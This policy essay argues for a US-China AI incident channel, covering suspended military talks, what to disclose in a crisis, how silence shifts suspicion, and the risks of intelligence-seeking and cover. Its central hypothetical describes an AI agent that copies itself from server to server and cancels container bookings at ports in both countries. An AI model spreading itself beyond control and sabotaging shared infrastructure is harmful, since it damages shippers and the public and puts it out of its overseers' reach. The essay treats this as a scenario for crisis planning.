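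Beijing had also suspended several military talks in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend one of these, the maritime safety talks, as a model for AI, and argue that such talks can last if they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. The maritime talks resumed in 2024, but a channel that can be suspended during a dispute may be unavailable when it is most needed. An AI channel run by civilian agencies might be less exposed to disputes between the armed forces, though Beijing could suspend that too.

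### A hypothetical: an unknown agent in two ports

Suppose an AI agent starts cancelling container bookings in a network that serves ports in Los Angeles and Shanghai. It copies itself from server to server and runs on a model that anyone can download. American intelligence has intercepted a message suggesting that criminals in a third country are responsible, but Chinese officials have not seen it and suspect an American agency.

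Within the first hour, the American duty officer could send: "AI agent disrupting container bookings since 06:10 UTC. Ports in both countries affected. Still spreading. Origin unknown. Next message by 08:00 UTC." Operators at the Chinese port can already see most of this, so the message reveals very little. The officer should not deny American responsibility yet, because he or she cannot have checked with every agency and company. If a denial proved false, the Chinese would have less reason to believe the next message.

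| | What each side could safely disclose | What it should hold back |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | Visible effects, start time, whether the agent is spreading, a contact and the time of the next message | Suspects, methods of detection, any secret sources |
| First day | Servers the agent contacts, digital fingerprints of its files, steps that stopped it, planned countermeasures that might affect the other country | The intercepted message, unrepaired flaws, weaknesses in other networks |

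By the end of the day, the shipping company may have found the servers and fingerprints in its own records, so each government could share them without revealing what its intelligence services know. If the only evidence of a server's role came from the intercept, American officials could first look for the same evidence in the company's records. If they didn't find it there, they would have to decide whether stopping the agent was worth the risk to their source.

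If Beijing doesn't reply, the Americans have to interpret the silence. Suppose they start with a 20% suspicion that China launched the agent. On a well-practised line, they expect China to acknowledge a message within an hour 90% of the time if it is innocent and 60% if it is guilty. An hour of silence raises their suspicion to 50%:

(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.5

A reply would lower the suspicion only to 14%, because a guilty state can answer too. If officials failed to answer equally often whether or not their state was responsible, silence would leave the suspicion at 20%. Regular practice therefore makes an unanswered message more alarming, even if the cause is only a technical fault. Both sides could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance to repeat the message by a second route and to wait a set time before deciding who was responsible. Meanwhile, each should keep defending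 its networks.

A Chinese scholar has also warned that a state could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. She recommends that the two countries run exercises on AI risks, either jointly or in parallel, and set up a way to communicate about incidents. The port case would suit an exercise because neither side would have to reveal anything about a real network.

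### Insight, cover and leaks

Some former US officials value AI talks partly for what they reveal about China. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, called them "how we get visibility into where China is going", as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Chu also said that without talks, the United States would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them.

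That is a reasonable argument for Americans, but it also gives Beijing a reason to send officials who will say as little as possible. The Chinese side can learn from the Americans too. If the two countries compare how they test models, each may discover which dangers the other's tests miss. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, would start with misuse by non-state actors, where the two governments' interests are closest.

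A government could also use talks as political cover for rejecting stricter rules. Trump said on the day he met Xi that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". A state could even report its own attack as a malfunction. The false report would still confirm that the state's model was involved and give the victim a claim to check, but the greater danger is that the victim would believe it and relax its defences. Talks may also achieve nothing. Before the Geneva meeting, Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* warned that they could become a "ritual airing of grievances".

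The incident channel is easier to justify than the wider dialogue. A short message about a disruption that both sides can see reveals little and could prevent a dangerous mistake. The dialogue's value as a source of intelligence is harder to judge, since neither government has published what it learned in Geneva. Washington and Beijing should therefore run the two separately, so that suspending the dialogue does not close the channel. They could also exchange daily test messages and publish how long each side took to acknowledge them, which would show outsiders that the channel works without exposing secrets.
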